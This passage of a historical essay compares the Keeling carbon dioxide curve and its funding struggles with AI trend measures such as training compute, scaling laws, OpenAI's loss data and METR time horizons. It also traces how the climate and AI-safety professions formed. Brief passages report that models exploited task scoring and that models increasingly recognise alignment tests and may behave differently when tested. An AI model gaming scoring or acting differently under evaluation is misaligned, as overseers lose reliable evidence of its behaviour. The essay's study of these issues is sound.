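Two years of excellent data were enough to establish that carbon dioxide was rising, but not how fast. The South Pole figure was misleadingly close to the 1.4 ppm a year that burning fossil fuel would have added if all the carbon dioxide had stayed in the air, so a reader might have concluded that the oceans were absorbing almost nothing. Keeling warned against this conclusion because the seasonal swing was several times larger than the yearly rise, and a small change in its cause could have hidden the oceans' effect. His later fit to readings from the US west coast between 1955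 and 1962 gives a rise of about 0.7 ppm a year, and by early 1962 he could tell that only about half the gas from fossil fuel was staying in the air.

The seasonal cycle can make carbon dioxide seem to be declining when it is rising from year to year. Mauna Loa's average for August 2026 was 427.55 ppm (Kalau 2026, *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*), which is lower than the 427.87 ppm that NOAA's *Trends in CO2* gives for July 2025. The proper comparison with July 2025 is July 2026, which was 1.25 ppm higher at 429.12 ppm.

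Even with the seasonal cycle removed, the line is not perfectly smooth. Keeling et al. (1976) found that the annual average CO2 concentration at Mauna Loa rose 3.4% between 1959 and 1971, more slowly in the mid-1960s and then faster. The rate at the South Pole varied in a similar way, so the variation came from the atmosphere and not from a fault in one instrument.

### Who would pay for the same number every year

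The Geophysical Year money was nearly gone by November 1958, eight months after the Mauna Loa readings began. Suess asked Revelle to transfer about $10,000 from Suess's carbon-14 research to Keeling's measurements, and turned to the Atomic Energy Commission to pay for his own laboratory instead. Agencies then let scientists they trusted move money between projects. The U.S. National Science Foundation later gave Keeling a grant.

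Congress cut science budgets a few years later. Keeling's whole programme needed roughly $100,000 a year. He shut down the continuous analyser at the South Pole at the end of 1963, and the Weather Bureau came close to closing the Mauna Loa observatory. The Mauna Loa analyser broke down in the spring of 1964, and Keeling had no full-time technician to repair it, so the curve has a gap of several months.

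In 1965 a panel of the president's science advisers called for measurements to continue "for at least the next several decades", but this brought in only minimal funding, and by 1970 the programme was in danger again. Officials at the National Science Foundation told Keeling that they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. They wanted discoveries, and one programme manager demanded two a year. Keeling was also asked to mark which parts of his work were basic research and which were routine, so that another agency could pay for the routine part, but he did not reply.

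The officials' objection was reasonable, since their job was to fund new science and Keeling was proposing to repeat the previous year's work. But measuring a trend requires repetition, which makes a long record convincing and also makes it a poor candidate for a research grant. No other agency was clearly responsible for keeping such a record.

The environmental movement changed this for a while. Between 1971 and 1975, federal money for monitoring changes in the global climate doubled twice, after years of stagnation. In 1973 a unit of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, took over the Mauna Loa observatory and saved it from another round of cuts. The unit grew out of an organisation that had tracked fallout from atomic bomb tests, and it funded the observatory from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification" because no other budget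 fit better.

Keeling's own programme still depended on one grant after another. At the start of 1981 it had no sponsor. The Department of Energy then agreed to fund it, but the incoming Reagan administration tried to end that funding. In 2013 Ralph Keeling had to appeal on Twitter for money to pay salaries. Without a settled budget, the Scripps programme barely qualified as an institution for most of its life. It outlasted its founder largely because individual scientists and officials kept rescuing it.

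Some of the money for Keeling's measurements came from industries that were causing the rise in carbon dioxide. In 1954 a foundation that car and oil companies had created to study smog was asked to fund his first survey, and it did. In 1982 a research institute backed by electric utilities gave his group a grant. This funding does not seem to have compromised the record. A funder could have stopped the measurements but could not easily have altered them unnoticed, because NOAA had been measuring the same air separately since 1974. Australia has also kept a record at Cape Grim in Tasmania since 1976 (Sen Gupta, Meissner and Raupach, 2025, *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change*).

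### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

Eruptions have interrupted the readings twice since 1964. One cut off the power for about five weeks in 1984. Another cut it off in November 2022, and a little over two weeks later Scripps had a replacement analyser running on Mauna Kea, a neighbouring volcano. Full monitoring resumed at Mauna Loa after about a year.

The latest danger is political. NOAA gives the Scripps programme an annual grant, runs the observatory, and provides staff who collect samples. Eos reported that on 30 June 2025 the Trump administration published a proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 that included no money for climate research and would end Mauna Loa's funding. The proposal would also have abolished NOAA's research office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations*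 (2026), Congress kept the office in the law passed in January 2026 but gave it nearly 10% less than its estimated 2025 funding.

The administration made the same proposal for fiscal 2027. Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* (April 2026) describes a plan to end funding for the whole network of monitoring stations, including Mauna Loa. Earlier that month, a pause in federal grants had forced the Colorado laboratory that analyses the network's air samples to send staff home. They returned after the money arrived on 16 April. By late July, a House of Representatives committee had backed keeping the research office with 2% less money, and the Senate had not yet introduced a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Congress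 then put off the decision by extending 2026 funding levels until 11 December 2026, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026).

The measurements have continued so far with less funding, but the curve's fame has not secured their future. Morgan and Keeling think fame may even hurt, because agencies organise their programmes around particular regions or disciplines, and few accept responsibility for measuring the planet as a whole.

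### Did the curve make the risk credible?

There is a good case that the Keeling curve made the climate warning more persuasive. Judging Plass's calculation takes some knowledge of physics, but anyone can see that a line is going up. Ralph Keeling recalls in *Counting his years in CO2* (Viste, 2026) that when his father's readings were spread across the table, a college friend remarked on how clean the data looked. The curve was also the main exhibit at a well-attended Senate hearing on carbon dioxide in April 1980. The following March, when the Department of Energy planned to stop funding the measurements, Representative Al Gore held a hearing with Revelle among the witnesses, and the embarrassing publicity helped save the measurements.

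In 1980, the senators were moved by a witness's map of the East Coast under a risen sea. After looking at it, Paul Tsongas, who was chairing, said "good-bye Miami" and went on through Boston, New Orleans and Charleston. The curve could convince him that the cause was real, but he needed the map to see what he might lose. The hearing also followed two years of briefings around Washington by an environmental campaigner and a scientist, who helped bring the curve to the senators' attention. The hearing led to no new institution, and within a year the government was trying to cut the monitoring that had produced its main exhibit, the curve.

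The rise in carbon dioxide was clear by the mid-1960s, but governments did not found the IPCC until 1988. If a clean trend were enough to make officials act, they would have acted some twenty years earlier, and they would surely have started by funding the measurements, which cost very little. The officials who kept threatening Keeling's grants mostly believed his numbers but found them dull.

In the late 1970s, Keeling called the rise in carbon dioxide "unquestionable" but still considered it an open question whether the rise endangered people by warming the world, though he noted that many scientists now claimed it did. The curve records a cause building up. It contains no temperatures, floods or failed harvests, so someone who saw only the curve could not tell whether 400 ppm was dangerous or harmless. For that they needed the calculations, or some sign that the climate was already changing.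 Viste says that change became clear in the late 1980s, which fits the timing of the IPCC's founding much better than the date of Keeling's discovery does.

The curve was plausibly necessary, even if it was not sufficient. Before 1960 a sceptic could deny that carbon dioxide was increasing, and within a few years this was no longer a serious position. It is less clear that the measurements had to come from Mauna Loa. Walter Bischof took over the Swedish measurements in 1959, soon distrusted their scatter, and switched to an infrared analyser. Keeling guessed that much better Scandinavian data would have appeared within a year or two, though many years might have passed before anyone matched the quality of his own. Even with a delay of ten years, the rise would have been beyond dispute before 1988.

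The curve may have mattered more to experts than to senators. Revelle and Suess had predicted that the oceans would take up much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuel, while older data suggested that nearly all of it stayed in the air. Four years of readings at Mauna Loa showed that about half did. This gave scientists a measured value for the first step in their calculations, converting tons of fuel burned into parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. By 1977 Keeling and a colleague had used the Mauna Loa and South Pole trends to calibrate a model of the carbon cycle. It predicted that carbon dioxide could rise as much as eightfold before the world ran out of coal, and stay well above its old level for at least a thousand years.

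## Compute, scaling laws and task length as measured trends for AI

People who worried about intelligent machines could point to a rising trend decades before 2018. In 1965, the year of Good's article on the intelligence explosion, the engineer Gordon Moore reported that the number of components chipmakers could cheaply fit on one chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. Moore's law was a good series by Keeling's standards, since anyone with a microscope could check the count. But nobody had a reason to fear a chip with more components, and officials treated the trend as good news. It did help create an institution, but one meant to keep the trend going. In 1988 the US government began paying about $100 million a year into Sematech, a consortium meant to keep American chipmakers competitive.

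Moravec tried to connect the trend line to thinking machines by estimating the brain's computing power. He started with the retina because engineers had already written programs that did some of its work, such as detecting edges and movement. In 1998 he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match a human retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so he scaled this up to roughly 100 trillion instructions a second, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s.

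Moravec's calculation resembles Plass's, but its crucial number was a guess about how brains work. In 1988 he had put that number at 10 trillion operations per second. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power for the foundation Open Philanthropy and gave a range whose top was 10,000 times its bottom. Computers that double in speed every two years would take about 27 years to cross that range. Moravec also had trend data for hardware but not for the programs that would have to run on it. Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer used for climate modelling, passed his 1988 figure in 2002.

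Chess ratings measured an actual machine ability over decades. A 1967 program was rated about 1,400, the level of an average club player. Another earned the American title of master in 1983, within the 10 to 25 years that Wiener's friends had expected, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so officials had little reason to see it as a step towards machines that might escape control.

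### Operations per training run

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI plotted training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law would have given about sevenfold growth over the same years.

Like Keeling's first figure for the South Pole, this rate came from a short record and was too high for the long run. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold a year. According to the Brussels think tank CFG, the research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. Even at fourfold a year, training compute grows a millionfold in ten years.

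Arithmetic operations are as well defined as molecules of carbon dioxide, but they are harder for outsiders to count. Leading AI companies now seldom publish how many they use to train a model, so researchers estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

Each operation also achieves more than it used to because algorithms have improved. CFG puts this improvement at about threefold a year, as if each ton of coal gave off three times as much carbon dioxide as a ton burned the year before. That estimate is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the methods and data sets published each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or slightly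 less than twofold a year.

Gains in training efficiency matter because lawmakers have based rules on training compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency triples every year, then two years after one developer trains a model at that threshold, another can match it with a ninth of the compute and avoid the presumption.

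### What ten times the compute buys

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its error, which researchers call loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. If it typically gives the right piece one chance in ten, the loss is about 2.3. Researchers also express loss as perplexity, the number of equally likely pieces that would produce the same loss, which in this case is 10.

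In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase compute, data and the size of the model. For compute, the fitted formula is approximately:

error = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the error takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, that takes roughly nine or ten years.

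Kaplan's formula gives a numerical output for a stated input, which Good's argument could not do. It resembles Myhre's formula for carbon dioxide, but Myhre fitted his to calculations based on the gas's absorption of infrared, which physicists can measure separately, whereas Kaplan's exponent came only from observing models in training. CFG describes scaling laws as "empirical observations, not natural laws".

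Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice after training more than 400 models. They concluded that model size and data should grow about equally, by a little over threefold each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher for the same compute. Their formula also includes a minimum error that no model can remove, because some of any text is unpredictable.

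*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that improvements in loss have come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. An official who saw only the 11% might reasonably think instead that progress was running out. The scaling law did not predict the loss at which a model would gain abilities in these areas. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

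### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026, the leading companies had published little loss data. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year in the first period and 14% in the second.

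A scaling law with steady growth in compute does not predict this. If compute grows by the same factor each year, the loss falls by the same percentage, so the yearly drop should slowly shrink. Something else must have changed at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity almost at once. Mowshowitz's reading of the data fits this explanation, since he finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If gw is right, the steep stretch is partly a recovery from an unusually flat one and may not last.

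The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the break is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but grants that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some real progress. OpenAI made the change with GPT-4o in 2024. If uncorrected, it would make the earlier trend look flatter and exaggerate its contrast with the later one, but it could hardly produce a break in 2026.

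Loss also leaves out much of what makes current models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Test-based measures of ability do not show the break of 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. AI researchers lack the agreement between instruments that Keeling had when he checked Mauna Loa against the South Pole.

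### Tasks measured in human hours

METR's best-known series tracks the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method.

1. Software engineers and other specialists attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.
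2. The AI model attempts each task six times, with tools.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, and re-score them.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises, and reads off the length at which it crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

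*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. After three years, a one-hour horizon would reach 35 hours at the slower rate and 512 hours, about three months of full-time work, at the faster rate.

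Later data favoured the faster pace. The essay *METR Time Horizons* reports that, on METR's enlarged set of tasks, the horizon of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026 but by March thought this much too low.

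By then METR had too few very long tasks to measure the model precisely. The model could do most of the shorter ones, so the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four to seven months, that interval covers between one and two years of progress. By comparison, the analyser at Mauna Loa can detect a few weeks' rise in carbon dioxide. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

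METR responded in November with a new set of tasks, some far longer and some more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The models were much less impressive on the new tasks where the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the results useful.

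### How the series compare with Keeling's

| Condition | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defined quantity | Yes, but it buys more each year | Yes, on one sample of text | Yes, for the tasks chosen |
| Fixed method | No, outsiders use varying estimates | Only within one company | No, METR has had to change the tasks |
| Room to keep measuring | Yes | Down to a floor | Not above 16 hours on the tasks used until November 2026 |
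| Independent of the people causing the change | Partly | No | Largely, for public models |
| Known route to harm | No | No | No |

Anyone could sample the air that Keeling measured, but outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees. METR got unusual access to Anthropic in 2026, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss data shows competitors where the company stands. Keeling's data had no such commercial value, so an oil company gained nothing by hiding the concentration of carbon dioxide over Hawaii, and could not have hidden it.

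Time horizons are a more independent measure, and their trend is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also affect the doubling time.

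A steady doubling time still might not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for them than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so claims that AI is improving exponentially depend on the choice of scale.

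This objection is correct, but it does not by itself distinguish AI from climate. A part per million is not an even unit of warming either, because each one adds slightly less heat than the one before. This unevenness causes no trouble because Myhre's formula converts parts per million into watts. Fithian's curve is a small step of the same kind, converting human time into difficulty for an AI system, but no one has a formula for converting that difficulty into harm.

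### Ability and danger

The time horizon is arguably AI's Keeling curve. Non-experts understand an hour of work more readily than a part per million. The horizon has risen steeply since 2019, and the trend has held up under reanalysis. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and reported similar exponential growth, though the horizons themselves differed widely.

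The main objection is that the series measures what models can do, while the old warning was about whether people could control machines. The horizon is relevant to only one of the two dangers Wiener described. If a model can do a day's work in an hour or two, its supervisor may not look until it has finished, which is close to Wiener's worry about speed. His other worry was that the machine's goal might differ from what people want. METR's chart provides no evidence about that, because two models with the same horizon could differ completely in how well they obey.

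Defenders of the series can reply that the Keeling curve has the same gap, since it records only a cause. They can also argue that ability limits danger. A model that fails at anything longer than a minute cannot carry out a plan that takes months, so short horizons were a good reason for reassurance, and that reason is disappearing as horizons lengthen. This is a good reply, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the climate calculation does. Researchers can calculate warming in degrees from Myhre's formula and a value for climate sensitivity, but they can't convert a 12-hour horizon into a probability that a model will escape control, or say whether a 120-hour horizon would make escape ten times as likely or no more likely.

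The limit may also be far from what models achieve in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from another index of ability. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam used extrapolations instead of METR's measurements and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. Developers also concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and most of the chart's tasks are of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability. The fourth used unusual conditions that recent training had not targeted.

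Measuring danger directly would answer the objection, and researchers do test whether models deceive people or resist correction. But models may behave differently when they are tested, a problem Keeling never had when sampling air. METR's *Notes* describes a study from November 2026 that compared 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend, with 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake. Results from such tests might therefore improve over time even if the models' underlying tendencies stayed the same.

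Pachocki and Kaplan want to use a trend without first settling how it leads to harm. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on levels of loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes shared measures but warns that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's position, adds that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Limits on carbon dioxide don't have this problem, because a country that emits less of it has reduced the cause of warming.

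### How official reports use the numbers

Task length has become the trend that officials cite. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, an international expert review. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI included a similar trend in its first report. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, which could let it complete work that takes people days or weeks.

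That wording is broader than METR's evidence, which comes mainly from software tasks at a 50% success rate. Fithian's results also show that a task's length is not the same as its complexity. The two ends of the panel's range differ almost fifteenfold after three years, but the panel was right to give a range because the data do not support a single figure.

Many people have also drawn conclusions from the graph that differ from the machine-intelligence warning. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost it endlessly, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Someone can accept all the data on the chart and conclude that the problem is unemployment, or that there is money to be made.

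The time horizon also cannot explain why governments began to build AI institutions, because Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and METR published the measure in 2025. The compute and loss series already existed by 2023 and may have helped to convince specialists. But officials could also try the technology for themselves by then, since ChatGPT had come out in November 2022.

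## A profession that takes the risk as its subject

Somebody has to make the calculations and take the readings, and few people can do that for long without pay. Callendar studied the climate in his spare time. According to AIP's *Government* (2026), hardly any institution before 1950 "gave a penny" specifically for research on climate change.

An established profession can supply what a lone enthusiast lacks:

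- salaried posts, so that someone can spend years on one question
- journals, with editors and referees who can recognise bad work
- shared data, often gathered for some other purpose
- students, who carry on when their teachers retire
- a reason to keep asking, such as a customer who needs an answer every day

A profession can have posts, journals, data and students and still ignore a risk, because nothing in its daily work leads its members to consider it. This was true of climatology in the 1950s and AI research in the 1960s.

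### Weather forecasting and the carbon dioxide question

Climatologists had good reason not to study climate change, even though they were the obvious people to do it. AIP's *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025) explains that most of them compiled averages and extremes for farmers and dam builders, and these records were useful only if the future resembled the past. A 1968 climatology textbook, published ten years after Keeling's first reading at Mauna Loa, stated that it did not specifically treat climatic change. By then, some customers had found that past records could be a poor guide. In the 1950s, firms building dams in central Africa asked climatologists how large a flood to expect, and then met a "fifty-year flood" in each of the next three years.

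Meteorologists were in a better position. Britain began issuing gale warnings after a storm wrecked the *Royal Charter* in 1859, and *The changing role of operational meteorology* (Davies, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) treats those warnings as the start of the forecasting profession. Because weather crosses borders, national services had to exchange readings. Their directors set up an international organisation in 1879. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), whose members are states, replaced it in 1951 and soon became a United Nations agency.

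Forecasting also brought money into meteorology. During the Second World War, Carl-Gustaf Rossby's meteorology department in Chicago trained about 1,700 people in one-year courses. Airlines and the armed forces kept up the demand after the war, and US federal funding for meteorological research grew sixfold in real terms between 1958 and 1967.

Very little of this was meant for climate research, but it produced a tool that climate researchers needed. *Origin and Design* (2022), a history of how the IPCC began, describes how forecasters moved from maps they drew by hand, using their own judgement, to maps calculated by computer. A weather model divides the air into boxes and applies the laws of motion and heat to each box, a few minutes at a time. It can forecast the next two days from today's readings. If it runs for years, it can no longer predict individual storms, but its average temperature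 and rainfall become stable. A researcher can then double the carbon dioxide, run the model again and compare the averages.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who led the early computer work in the United States, wanted from the start to predict daily weather and also to calculate the circulation of the whole atmosphere. He told the US Navy about both aims and said the circulation work might one day show how to change a region's climate on purpose. The laboratory where Manabe and Wetherald later calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide grew out of this project.

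Geophysics, the wider study of the Earth's air, oceans and interior, supplied journals and international projects. In 1949 Swedish geophysicists founded the journal *Tellus*, which published Plass's 1956 paper, Revelle and Suess's 1957 paper and Keeling's 1960 paper. It published about a fifth of the work from 1940 to 1960 that Weart cites in his history of climate science.

The largest project was the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, in which several thousand scientists from 67 nations coordinated their measurements. Climate change ranked low among its priorities, according to AIP's *International Cooperation* (2026). The American and Soviet governments funded it largely for prestige and for data that might be useful in a war. But there was enough money for minor topics, including Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide. AIP thinks that without that money, the discovery that carbon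 dioxide was rising might have come a decade or more later.

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the United Nations for cooperation in "weather prediction and eventually in weather control". The WMO gave the planning to Wexler of the US Weather Bureau and Victor Bugaev of the Soviet Union. They organised the World Weather Watch, which gathers readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations. Much of the work consisted of getting countries to agree on how, and how often, to measure the wind. This was tedious, but without common methods nobody could find a trend in the readings.

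In 1967 the WMO and an association of scientific unions set up the Global Atmospheric Research Programme. Governments paid for it mainly because they wanted better weather forecasts, but its organisers knew that carbon dioxide was rising and meant to study climate too. Its first chairman was Bolin, who had helped explain why the oceans would not quickly absorb the extra gas. He got the job mainly because he was good at persuading people to work together, but it put an expert on carbon dioxide in charge of an international research programme.

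### What the armed forces paid for

The armed forces paid for research on both climate and machine intelligence, so military funding does not explain why only climate risk gained a profession devoted to studying it.

Revelle and Suess studied carbon dioxide under a general contract between Scripps and the US Office of Naval Research. In a progress report of July 1956, Revelle mentioned the gas as a way to measure how fast the ocean turns over, then discussed the disposal of radioactive waste, which interested the Navy more. According to the American Institute of Physics, a nuclear test helped him. In May 1955 the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission exploded a bomb deep underwater, and Revelle's team found that the residue had spread over a hundred square kilometres in sheets only about a metre thick. The layers of water were hardly mixing. The team concluded that waste put into the upper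 ocean might stay there for many years, and the same was true of carbon dioxide.

Plass had a similar arrangement. He was working with a Navy-funded group that studied how infrared passes through air, which interested designers of heat-seeking missiles. During that time he came across the discredited carbon dioxide theory in his general reading. He wrote up his results in the evenings while working on weapons at Lockheed. AIP concludes that the US military had funded the answer to a question it had never considered.

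The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. But the Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program. From 1962 most of the money for AI came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, justified the spending by arguing that AI would help commanders control their forces.

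AI researchers were not short of funds. One ARPA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or roughly $770,000, on AI, with few specific objectives. In the mid-1960s the US government spent about $50 million a year on meteorological research, of which a few percent, perhaps $1 million to $2 million, went to climate change. A single AI laboratory therefore received about half as much as all US research on climate change. ARPA also built up centres at Carnegie and Stanford, where student numbers grew quickly.

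The Navy and ARPA funded research for different purposes. The Navy wanted to know how the ocean behaves, and people who measure the ocean carefully will also learn things nobody asked them to find. ARPA wanted machines that could perform tasks. If a program failed to prove a theorem, researchers learned how to write a better program, and if it succeeded, they had a proof. They learned little from either result about whether people could control a far more capable machine.

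This distinction is not absolute. Some officers hoped to use the weather as a weapon, and by the early 1970s the National Science Foundation was spending almost as much on changing the weather as on all its other atmospheric research. Still, anyone who wants to make rain has to know how much would have fallen anyway, which leads easily to asking what people are changing by accident. ARPA did not forbid research on control, either. Its early grants were loose enough that AI researchers regarded their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Someone could probably have spent part of the money on Wiener's question, but the work did not require it.

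### Why nobody owned the machine question

Cybernetics was the natural field for studying machine risk, since its subject was control and its founder had given the warning. But it never became a secure profession. It grew out of a series of conferences in the late 1940s and early 1950s. According to Umpleby's *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008), several professional societies interpreted it in different ways. At its peak, people expected it to help with everything from engineering to town planning. By the late 1960s, the hope of uniting so many sciences had faded. According to a review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), cybernetics has largely vanished as an independent discipline, though many of its ideas survive in other fields.

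Wiener's pacifism probably made this worse, because he refused military funding when the armed forces were the richest patrons of American science. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* points out the irony that the Central Intelligence Agency created the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, the year he died, because it feared that the Soviet Union was ahead.

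The researchers who did take military money had deliberately kept their distance from Wiener. John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth workshop, later wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) quotes him as wanting to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru or having to argue with him". His stated objection to cybernetics was that it concentrated too much on analogue feedback, and there is no sign that he was trying to avoid Wiener's warning. But as a result, the new field started without the one senior figure who had made control of machines his subject.

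Researchers defined the new field by what they would build. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (1994) quotes the workshop proposal, which aimed to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". The proposal's goals therefore included self-improvement, on which Good's intelligence explosion depends.

AI also had no equivalent of the weather service. If a forecaster misses a gale, sailors know by the next day, so the service has to keep measuring and improving. In the 1960s no government department depended on knowing what computers would be able to do in 1985, so nobody had to explain why a prediction had been wrong.

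### The first posts in AI safety

The first organisation in what became AI safety, the Singularity Institute, opened in 2000, thirty years after Good had asked for an association. It was founded to build advanced AI and turned to the risks within a few years. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which paid a handful of academics to study threats to human survival, including AI. Computer science departments were slower. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016.

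About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and the rest in policy, advocacy and related work. These estimates cover staff at organisations known for such work, but they omit some academics and many Chinese groups, and include some people who spend only part of their time on advanced AI.

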